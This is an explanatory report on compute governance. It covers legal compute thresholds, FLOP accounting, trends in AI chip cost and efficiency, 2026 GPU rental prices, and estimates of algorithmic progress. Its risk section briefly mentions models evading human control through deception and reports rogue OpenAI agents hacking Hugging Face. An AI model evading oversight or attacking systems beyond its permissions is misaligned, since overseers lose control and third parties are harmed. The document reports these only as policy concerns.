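# Cheaper AI hardware and the difficulty of tracking dangerous training runs

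## Why regulators watch large training runs

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing hardware that AI developers depend on. Because chips have to be made, shipped, housed and powered, they are easier to track than software or ideas, which are easy to copy and leave few traces. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have therefore tied legal duties to the amount of computation that goes into an AI model, and proposals for an international treaty would do the same. This approach works as long as a powerful model needs a large and expensive stock of chips. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve every year, so the future of compute governance depends on how fast that happens and what regulators can still observe.

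### What a training run is and how to count its size

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them. The weights begin as random values. In a training run, the developer's computers take in text piece by piece, predict each next piece, measure how wrong the prediction was, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The pieces, called tokens, are word fragments of a few letters each, and a large run processes trillions of them. Developers call this first and largest stage pre-training. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by training it on worked examples or by rewarding answers that people approve or that pass automatic checks.

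The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares a run's total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to how fast it can go.

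For most language models a short formula gives the total:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the procedure just described. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the correction to each weight takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the formula to companies that need to know whether the law covers them. One of its examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

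The Commission also accepts a count based on hardware: number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation, where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In its example, a model used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a yardstick. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and half of peak speed, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s a little over three weeks. This formula lets a regulator convert between a compute threshold in a statute and a quantity of equipment.

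Neither formula specifies which computation to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The Commission also counts post-training and the generation of private synthetic data for training, including samples the developer discards. It excludes safety tests, exploratory research and, in distillation, the original training of the "parent" model. Distillation is the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, so a distilled model's abilities can depend on far more computation than its total includes. The Commission allows providers' estimates to be off by 30 per cent in either direction, which is tolerable for a threshold that only has to sort models by order of magnitude.

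### Why more computation has meant more ability

A model's error on unseen text falls predictably as training computation grows, provided that parameters and data grow too. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in computation removes roughly the same share of the reducible error. A developer can therefore train a few small models and extrapolate from their results to forecast the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. Companies acted on such forecasts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

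Practical skills have improved less smoothly with training compute. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's early large language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may well be right about the scores, but success in practice is often all-or-nothing too, since a piece of attack software either works or it doesn't. A FLOP total can help estimate a model's general capability, but it doesn't show which particular skills the model has. The journal article therefore treats a threshold as a filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, not as a finding that they are harmful.

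The pattern has exceptions. Specialised systems have done impressive things in narrow fields with little computation, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability.

### What makes a run dangerous

Regulators watch large training runs because of what the resulting models might do. The US executive order of October 2023 contains a fairly standard list of concerns: that a model could substantially help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The European Commission also counts loss of control over a model among the "systemic risks" of the most advanced systems. Another concern is that if models can do most of the work of designing their successors, development could move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it.

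Some of this has already happened. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. It also reports a warning from the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that cases like the hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur. The EU's AI Office now includes the automation of AI research in its reviews. The developers in these incidents are among the largest in the world, which fits the idea that dangerous abilities appear first in very large runs, but the incidents don't show how long those abilities remain limited to such runs.

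Regulators intervene at training, even though the harm comes later, largely because a finished model is a file that can be copied. Once its weights are public or stolen, anyone with a copy can run it and train it further, and no authority can recall it. A regulator who knows about a run in advance can ask for tests and for security around the weights while a single developer still controls them.

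### Four properties of computation

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through hardware. AI development needs data, algorithms and computation, plus people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms can be shared with any number of users without the first one losing anything. Computation can't be shared this way, and the paper identifies four properties that set it apart.

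It is *detectable*. A large run takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a big data centre with a heavy demand for electricity.

AI hardware is *excludable*, meaning a supplier or a state can keep someone from having it. Only one buyer can have a given chip, but anyone can use a published algorithm.

Compute is *quantifiable*. Developers can report how many chips and operations they use, and outsiders can, at least in principle, check those numbers. The journal article notes that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, but can't do the same for the model's abilities.

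The supply of AI hardware is concentrated. A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Dutch company, ASML, sold all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. A government that can influence a few of these firms can affect the world's supply.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could help governments do three things: see who is developing what, steer computation toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. Their examples include compulsory reports by cloud companies, an international register of chips, and hardware that would let a risky run proceed only with several parties' consent. They disagree among themselves about which of these are desirable, and they warn about threats to privacy and the concentration of power.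 They also list algorithmic progress, hardware progress, and small specialised models with dangerous abilities as problems. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and periodically reviewing which hardware the controls cover.

The four properties depend on scale to different degrees. Detectability depends on it almost entirely, since ten thousand chips in one building are much easier to spot than a few dozen. Supply concentration hardly depends on scale, because the same few factories make the chips for large and small buyers. If dangerous runs shrink, the case for watching buildings should therefore weaken well before the case for watching the chip supply.

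### The thresholds in law at the end of 2026

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first legal instrument to use a training compute threshold. It required companies to report their training plans, their protection of the weights, and the results of adversarial testing to the federal government for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so the drafters evidently believed that smaller runs could also be dangerous.

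The order also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, based on the capacity of a site rather than the size of a run. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster above the threshold had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory reach 10^20 operations per second. At the chip speed in the Commission's example, that is about 100,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks at half of peak speed. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

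The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This year's amendments kept that threshold, which still appears in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware. A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

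These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Critics consider the 10^25 threshold out of date, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. According to Uuk, civil-society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders this autumn that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about computation.

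California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers of these models that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, according to the law firm DWT (2025). Legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

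New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original version applied above 10^26 operations. The amended version places the most significant obligations on "large frontier developers", which it distinguishes by annual revenue of $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Both state laws face some federal pressure. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that an executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they find too burdensome.

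The revenue test made sense when only rich companies could afford 10^26 operations, but as the price falls, a company with modest revenue could use that much computation to train a model and avoid the strictest duties in both states. The three surviving laws apply to models and their developers, and none has a threshold for computing clusters. The rule that required companies to report the location of large sites ended with the 2023 order.

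### The chain of assumptions

Regulating AI by the amount of computation used in training rests on three claims, each dependent on the one before: a model with dangerous abilities takes a great deal of computation to train, that much computation takes a great many AI chips, and that many chips have to be housed at a site outsiders can find. These claims were reasonable for the largest runs of 2023 and 2024. The American cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide because the chips alone would draw some 70 megawatts, before cooling.

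All three claims depend on the technology of the time. Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Faster chips reduce the number of chips needed for that computation, and more efficient ones reduce the power supply that makes a site easy to detect. Methods for training one model across several locations reduce the need for a single visible site, which was part of the 2023 order's definition of a cluster.

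How well regulators can detect dangerous training runs depends on which of two changes comes first. If developers can spread a large run over many buildings, satellite images of any one building become much less useful, but the run still needs all its chips, and a regulator who tracks chip sales may still notice them. If a dangerous model can eventually be trained with little computation, there is no large chip purchase to notice either.

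## How fast AI chips get cheaper and use less energy

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold rose by about 49 per cent a year after inflation between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 36 to 66 per cent. At a rate of 49 per cent, a dollar buys twice the computing speed after 1.7 years, and the chips for a training run of fixed size and length get about a third cheaper each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives that rate.

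### How Epoch AI arrives at 49 per cent

For each quarter, Epoch adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by what the buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works with. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it uses shorter numbers.

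The formula weights each chip by the money spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion on the chips that Epoch covers. More than half went to Nvidia's GB300, which gave 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. Google's TPU v6e gave 5.88 times the H100's performance per dollar, but it accounted for only $1.6 billion of spending. The weighted average for the quarter was about 2.3.

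Average performance per dollar rose unevenly. From 2023 to mid-2024 it grew by only 6 per cent a year, because most of the money went to the H100, whose price hardly changed (Epoch uses $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 for 2025). It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Most had switched by late 2025, and Epoch's quarterly figures imply a rise of only two or three per cent between the last two quarters of that year.

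The 49 per cent is thus the slope of a line through one plateau and one jump. Comparing only the first and last quarters, from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, gives about 40 per cent a year. Over a longer period, the rate is again just under 50 per cent a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as its P100 did at launch in 2016, but has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective after nine years.

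### Why other series give lower figures

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025. They found that performance per dollar grew by 40.8 per cent a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3 per cent in 32-bit. Each chip model counts once, however many Nvidia sold, and the prices are release prices, not adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch's rate is 45 per cent, about four percentage points above the 16-bit figure and well within Epoch's margin of error.

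In an older Epoch AI series, performance per dollar for the graphics processors used in machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, or rose about 40 per cent a year. The newer estimate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) is lower. For this estimate, Epoch AI priced each chip as an eighth of a complete eight-chip server, which adds the cost of the surrounding equipment, and adjusted for inflation with an index of prices in the data industry.

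| Series | Basis | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold | Bit-adjusted speed, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit speed, each Nvidia model once, 2007–2025 | 41% |
| Epoch AI, older series | Machine-learning processors, each model once | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit speed, same chips | 31% |
| Rahman | Leading chips, priced with their servers | about 30% |

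The choice of number format can change the measured improvement in computation per dollar by a factor of two. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100. But the H100 cost six times as much at release, and the 16-bit speeds that Epoch AI lists for the two chips differ by a factor of about 50, so the improvement at 16 bits is only eight or nine times per dollar. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would account for the remaining factor of two. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit speeds, although according to its notes, modern training mostly runs in shorter and faster formats.

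These differences compound over time. After ten years, growth of 30 per cent a year multiplies performance per dollar by 14, growth of 40 per cent by 29, and growth of 49 per cent by 54. Anyone setting a rule meant to last a decade would need to allow for that whole range.

### Transistors and number formats

Chipmakers have packed more transistors onto each chip with every generation, and the H100 has 80 billion. Epoch AI finds that manufacturing gains like this and designs suited to AI raised the speed of machine-learning chips in 16-bit arithmetic by 36 per cent a year, and that specialised circuits raised it further. The most important of these circuits are Nvidia's Tensor Cores, introduced with the V100 chip in 2017. An ordinary core multiplies and adds one pair of numbers at a time, whereas a first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers at once, which takes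 64 multiplications. Tensor Cores raised the V100's 16-bit speed from 31 trillion to about 120 trillion operations per second. Later Tensor Cores handle larger grids, but the gain from adding them for the first time cannot be repeated.

Shorter number formats have also made chips faster. A 32-bit format can distinguish about four billion values, a 16-bit format about 65,000, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format only 16. Many AI computations still work at low precision, and short numbers need less memory and much less circuitry. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs around 300 transistors, while one for 16-bit numbers needs perhaps 4,800. In practice, halving the number of bits about doubles a chip's speed, so the move from 32 bits to 4 has made chips roughly eight times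 faster.

This source of progress is nearly exhausted. Two more halvings would reduce a 4-bit number to a single bit, and Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". Del Sozzo and colleagues agree, and they criticise "Huang's law", a popular rule of thumb for the progress of Nvidia's chips, for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent growth rate.

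Developers also can't always use the shortest number format. The GB200 and GB300 have the same 16-bit speed, yet in Epoch's sales data the GB300 is about a third better per dollar, presumably because its 4-bit arithmetic is much faster. The Washington think tank IFP estimates that advanced chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, reach about 70 per cent of Blackwell's price-performance for training. That makes Blackwell about 1.4 times better, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 times in Epoch's specification-sheet figures. For training, the gain after mid-2024 may therefore have been much smaller than the doubling it appeared to be.

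By a rough calculation, about half of the long-run growth in AI chips' cost-effectiveness seems to have come from gains that can't be repeated. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 overall and about 23 times in 16-bit arithmetic, so 4-bit speed accounts for a factor of 1.6. The first Tensor Cores account for another factor of about four. The remaining sixfold improvement over nine years, or a little over 20 per cent a year, came from denser transistors and everything else. Engineers may well find another improvement as large as Tensor Cores.

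### Memory, packaging and margins

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. A chip has to fetch the weights and data it works on, and if they arrive too slowly, the processor sits idle. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of the attached memory took more than three years to double. Per dollar, bandwidth grew by only 7.8 per cent a year. Bandwidth made one large jump, in 2016, when Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and mounted close to the processor. This more than doubled the bandwidth of the best earlier chip. High-bandwidth memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip, and three companies make most of it.

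Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. But it measures capacity to run finished models, so it doesn't show that training got cheaper at the same pace.

Nvidia has used packaging, the assembly of silicon and memory into one finished unit, to get around a limit on chip size. The machines that print circuits can only expose a certain area at once, and Nvidia's largest chips had nearly filled that area. Since Blackwell, Nvidia has joined separate pieces of silicon with a very fast link so that they work as a single chip. Smaller pieces are cheaper to make because a defect spoils less silicon. Nvidia can keep adding pieces, but each one costs money and draws power,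 so packaging raises speed per chip more than speed per dollar. The rated power of Nvidia's top chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts for the B300 in 2025.

Buyers gain less from a faster chip when the seller takes a larger margin. The H100 is about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, in 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI's data shows that in early 2023 it gave buyers only about 27 per cent more performance per dollar, because its price was also higher. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay their manufacturing partners a smaller markup than Nvidia charges, which partly explains the TPU v6e's high performance per dollar. An outside customer would probably have paid more for the TPU, and Epoch's data doesn't yet include Google's recent sales to other companies.

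Stronger competition could therefore make computing much cheaper without any technical progress, but there is a limit to how far profit margins can fall. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD's best chip of 2025 was slightly faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit calculations. They still don't expect a major shift in the market, in part because so much AI software relies on Nvidia's programming tools. Export controls, by contrast, have made computing more expensive. The H20, which Nvidia sold to China, gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

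### Energy efficiency and its limits

Epoch AI's usual estimate is that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40 per cent a year. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compares chips by their 16-bit speed per watt, which for the H100 is up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40 per cent. The November 2026 overview of AI chips pairs that rate with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because efficiency growing by 40 per cent a year doubles in about two years. A doubling time of 2.7 years corresponds to annual growth of 29 per cent.

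The lower figure fits recent chips better. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of just over 30 per cent a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the gain for leading chips at about tenfold in a decade, or 26 per cent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 55 per cent a year for Nvidia's best chip of each year, but they use 32-bit speeds for the chips before 2016 and 16-bit speeds after that, so their trend includes the gain from changing format. At constant precision, 30 per cent a year seems the safer assumption and 40 per cent the optimistic one.

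Over the long run, performance per watt and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a million dollars' worth of chips draws about as much power as it used to. But a training run of a fixed size needs less power with each generation of chips.

Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is a few times 10^-21 joules. A transistor that holds its state reliably needs 10 to 100 times more energy per switch. Ho and colleagues multiply this energy by the 30 to 3,000 transistors that they estimate must switch for one 4-bit operation. This implies a ceiling of roughly 2 × 10^16 operations per joule, counting only the energy used in switching.

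The energy used by wires lowers that ceiling. Sending a signal along a wire requires charging the wire, and the energy this takes depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Transistors have shrunk, but the charge that a centimetre of wire needs at a given voltage has barely changed in the past decade or two, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Spacing the wires further apart would help, but signals would then have to travel further, and light covers only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100. Including wiring and leakage, Ho and colleagues estimate a limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

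The B300's rated speed and power imply about 1.3 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, several hundred times below the limit. If efficiency improves by 30 to 40 per cent a year, chips would reach the limit in roughly 18 to 23 years. But the estimate of the limit is very uncertain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that builds on it, uses a range from 1.6 × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per joule. At the bottom of that range, efficiency would stop improving within about a decade. The calculation also assumes that chips keep discarding the energy stored in their circuits as heat. "Reversible" designs could in principle recover some of that energy, but they would need a very different kind of chip.

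### What users paid in 2026

Most small developers rent their chips by the hour. The rent for an old chip should fall when a new one does the same work for less, and for a while it did. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, a fall of about 20 per cent a year. If rents had kept pace with Epoch's 49 per cent trend, the October figure would have been about $1.10.

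SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the one-year price of renting an H100 then rose by almost 40 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI agents and for image and video generation absorbed the spare capacity, although most observers had expected the arrival of Blackwell to push H100 rents down considerably. By March it was nearly impossible to rent an H100 or a B200 for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

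Memory made the shortage worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their levels a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of components, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because the returns no longer looked high enough.

Prices stayed high into the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual deals in mid-October averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised offer was $3.53. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon had raised its price for reserved blocks of H100s from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October. These are different kinds of price, but none shows a return to 2025 levels.

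A training run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100-hours at half of peak speed. At SemiAnalysis's one-year rates, that cost about $9.5 million in October 2025 and $13 million the following March, even though the chips on sale were better than ever.

Newer chips still gave renters who could find them more for their money. In SemiAnalysis's spring figures, a B200 cost about 30 per cent more per hour than an H100 and had more than twice its 16-bit speed. By late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied price at $9.52 an hour. This isn't directly comparable with SemiAnalysis's $3.68, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is a real increase.

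Purchase prices haven't fallen much either. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a cloud vendor's guide, found new H100 cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, close to what buyers paid in 2023. Evidence on second-hand prices is poor. IntuitionLabs cites a claim by another company, CloudZero, that used H100s sell for $6,000 to $22,000. The bottom of that range is hard to believe in the current market. A $6,000 card rented out constantly at $2.74 an hour would earn back its price in about three months, before electricity and server costs, so few owners would sell at that price.

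Older AI chips are still in demand, so their owners have good reason to keep them. Stanford HAI counts 84 notable AI models trained on A100-class hardware up to 2025, and 28 on H100s. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases until 2028, six years after the chip's release. While this demand lasts, fewer old chips will reach the second-hand market, where buyers with little money would look for them.

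## How the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls

Cheaper chips lower the price of each operation. Better methods and data lower the number of operations that a developer needs to reach a given ability. The two savings multiply:

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (hardware gain × algorithmic gain)^t

The hardware gain is the factor by which price-performance grows each year, or 1.49 if chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which the computation needed to train a model of fixed ability falls each year. With a gain of 3, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the operations. "Algorithmic" is a loose name, because most estimates also count better data.

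The formula covers only the computing cost of the final run, not salaries, failed experiments or data. Data has become expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to an essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter. Some of the apparent saving on computation is therefore offset by spending elsewhere.

Researchers disagree far more about the gain from better algorithms than about the gain from better hardware. Published estimates of the algorithmic gain range from 1.6× to 60× a year. Over three years, the lowest estimate implies a fourfold saving and the highest a saving of more than 200,000-fold.

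### The historical estimate

The most commonly quoted figure, about 3× a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI. The study fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models, relating each one's error in predicting text to its size, training data and date. It found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8× a year, with a range from 1.8× to 5.3×.

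The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so the estimate leaves out the training methods behind today's reasoning models. It also assumes, doubtfully, that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. In the newsletter essay, one of the study's co-authors accepts that this assumption could have made the measured rate as much as nine times too fast. With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year.

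### Why the gain may depend on scale

The historical estimate implies that the computation needed to train a model of fixed ability fell about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. A reduction that large should be traceable to important inventions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for these inventions through ablation experiments, in which they trained small models with and without each well-known improvement and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same error.

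Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer used in today's language models, gave a 7.9-fold saving. Multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Published estimates for improvements that the team didn't test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still a factor of 290 short of 22,000.

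Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by a few changes that save more as runs get larger. By the scaling law, the error that training can remove falls roughly as a power of the computation C:

reducible error = A × C^(−α)

A new method that only lowers A saves the same proportion of computation in every run. One that raises α makes the error fall faster as runs grow, so the saving grows too:

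saving = constant × C^(1 − α_old ÷ α_new)

Here C is the computation the old method would need. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

The advantage reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a notable model of 2023. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022 contributes another 3.7-fold, after researchers found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. All other improvements contribute 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold over eleven years, or 2.1× a year. At 10^16 FLOP, research over the same period may have reduced the compute needed only 20-fold, which is slower than the progress of hardware.

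These large-scale figures are extrapolated from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the runs they are meant to explain, so a small error in α changes the figures a lot. The team ran no experiments on data and considered no inventions after 2023. But the measured gap did widen with scale, and the account fits the small size of the individual improvements better than a steady stream of discoveries does.

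If this is right, a forecaster can't simply assume that the historical rate will continue. The field has already switched from LSTMs to Transformers, and developers gain more from that switch only by training larger models. The efficiency of ever-larger modern models appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A model of fixed ability needs a smaller training run each year, so any new method whose benefit also grows with scale would save less on it than on the frontier models of the day.

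### Newer estimates, from 1.6× to 60×

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses data from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. The rules fix the dataset and roughly fix the size of the model, so the records mostly show the effect of better methods. Compared with GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which the contest is based, the gain is about 1.6× a year. Including better data and better use of it raises this to about 2.2×, but the higher figure is partly guesswork because OpenAI published so little about GPT-2's training. Contestants also find tricks that work only for one small model, and the contest misses methods that help only in large runs.

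*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examines the cost of using a finished model. The researchers calculated the price of running each model through a whole benchmark, such as a set of graduate-level science questions. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they then considered only open-weight models, which any cloud company can offer. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about 3× a year.

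This agrees with the historical estimate, but largely by coincidence. A model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train, or may have learned from one that was. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) attributes most of the 3× to distillation, as developers transfer the abilities of improving large models to small ones.

The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of a composite benchmark index, the paper tracks how the least computation any developer had used to reach that level fell over time. A line fitted through these records gives a rate of progress for the level. The weighted average of the rates is close to 60× a year, and the median is 16×. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

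MIRI's method counts everything that helps a developer catch up, including post-training and text generated by stronger models. This makes it relevant to regulators, who want to know how soon others can match a leading model. But it is a weak measure of a steady trend. Most of the trend lines for the more capable models cover less than nine months and pass through only a few models, and one implies a fall of 30,000× a year.

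A line can also start too high if the first developer to reach a level was wasteful, which makes the next developer's improvement look larger than it was. Critics pointed to xAI's Grok 3 and the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models as examples, but leaving both out only lowers the average to 44× and doesn't change the median. Two other objections seem harder to answer, that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that many of the later models reason at length before they answer, which moves part of the cost from training to use.

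*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a similar calculation as a check on its main results. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the check gives a central estimate of 10× a year, with individual values from 2× to 400×. The paper's main method gives 6× a year.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small model of fixed size and data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
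| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Epoch AI | Error in pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of using open-weight models, hardware gains removed, 2024–2025 | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark ability against training computation | 6× |
| MIRI | Least computation that reached a benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16×–60× |

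Attempts to combine the evidence have produced different estimates with wide ranges. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates, giving most weight to the cost of using models, and estimates 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of 10× when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. For a developer who trains from scratch, rates between 1.6× and 3× are best supported. A developer who can learn from stronger existing models should progress faster, but nobody has measured that rate well.

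### A worked example

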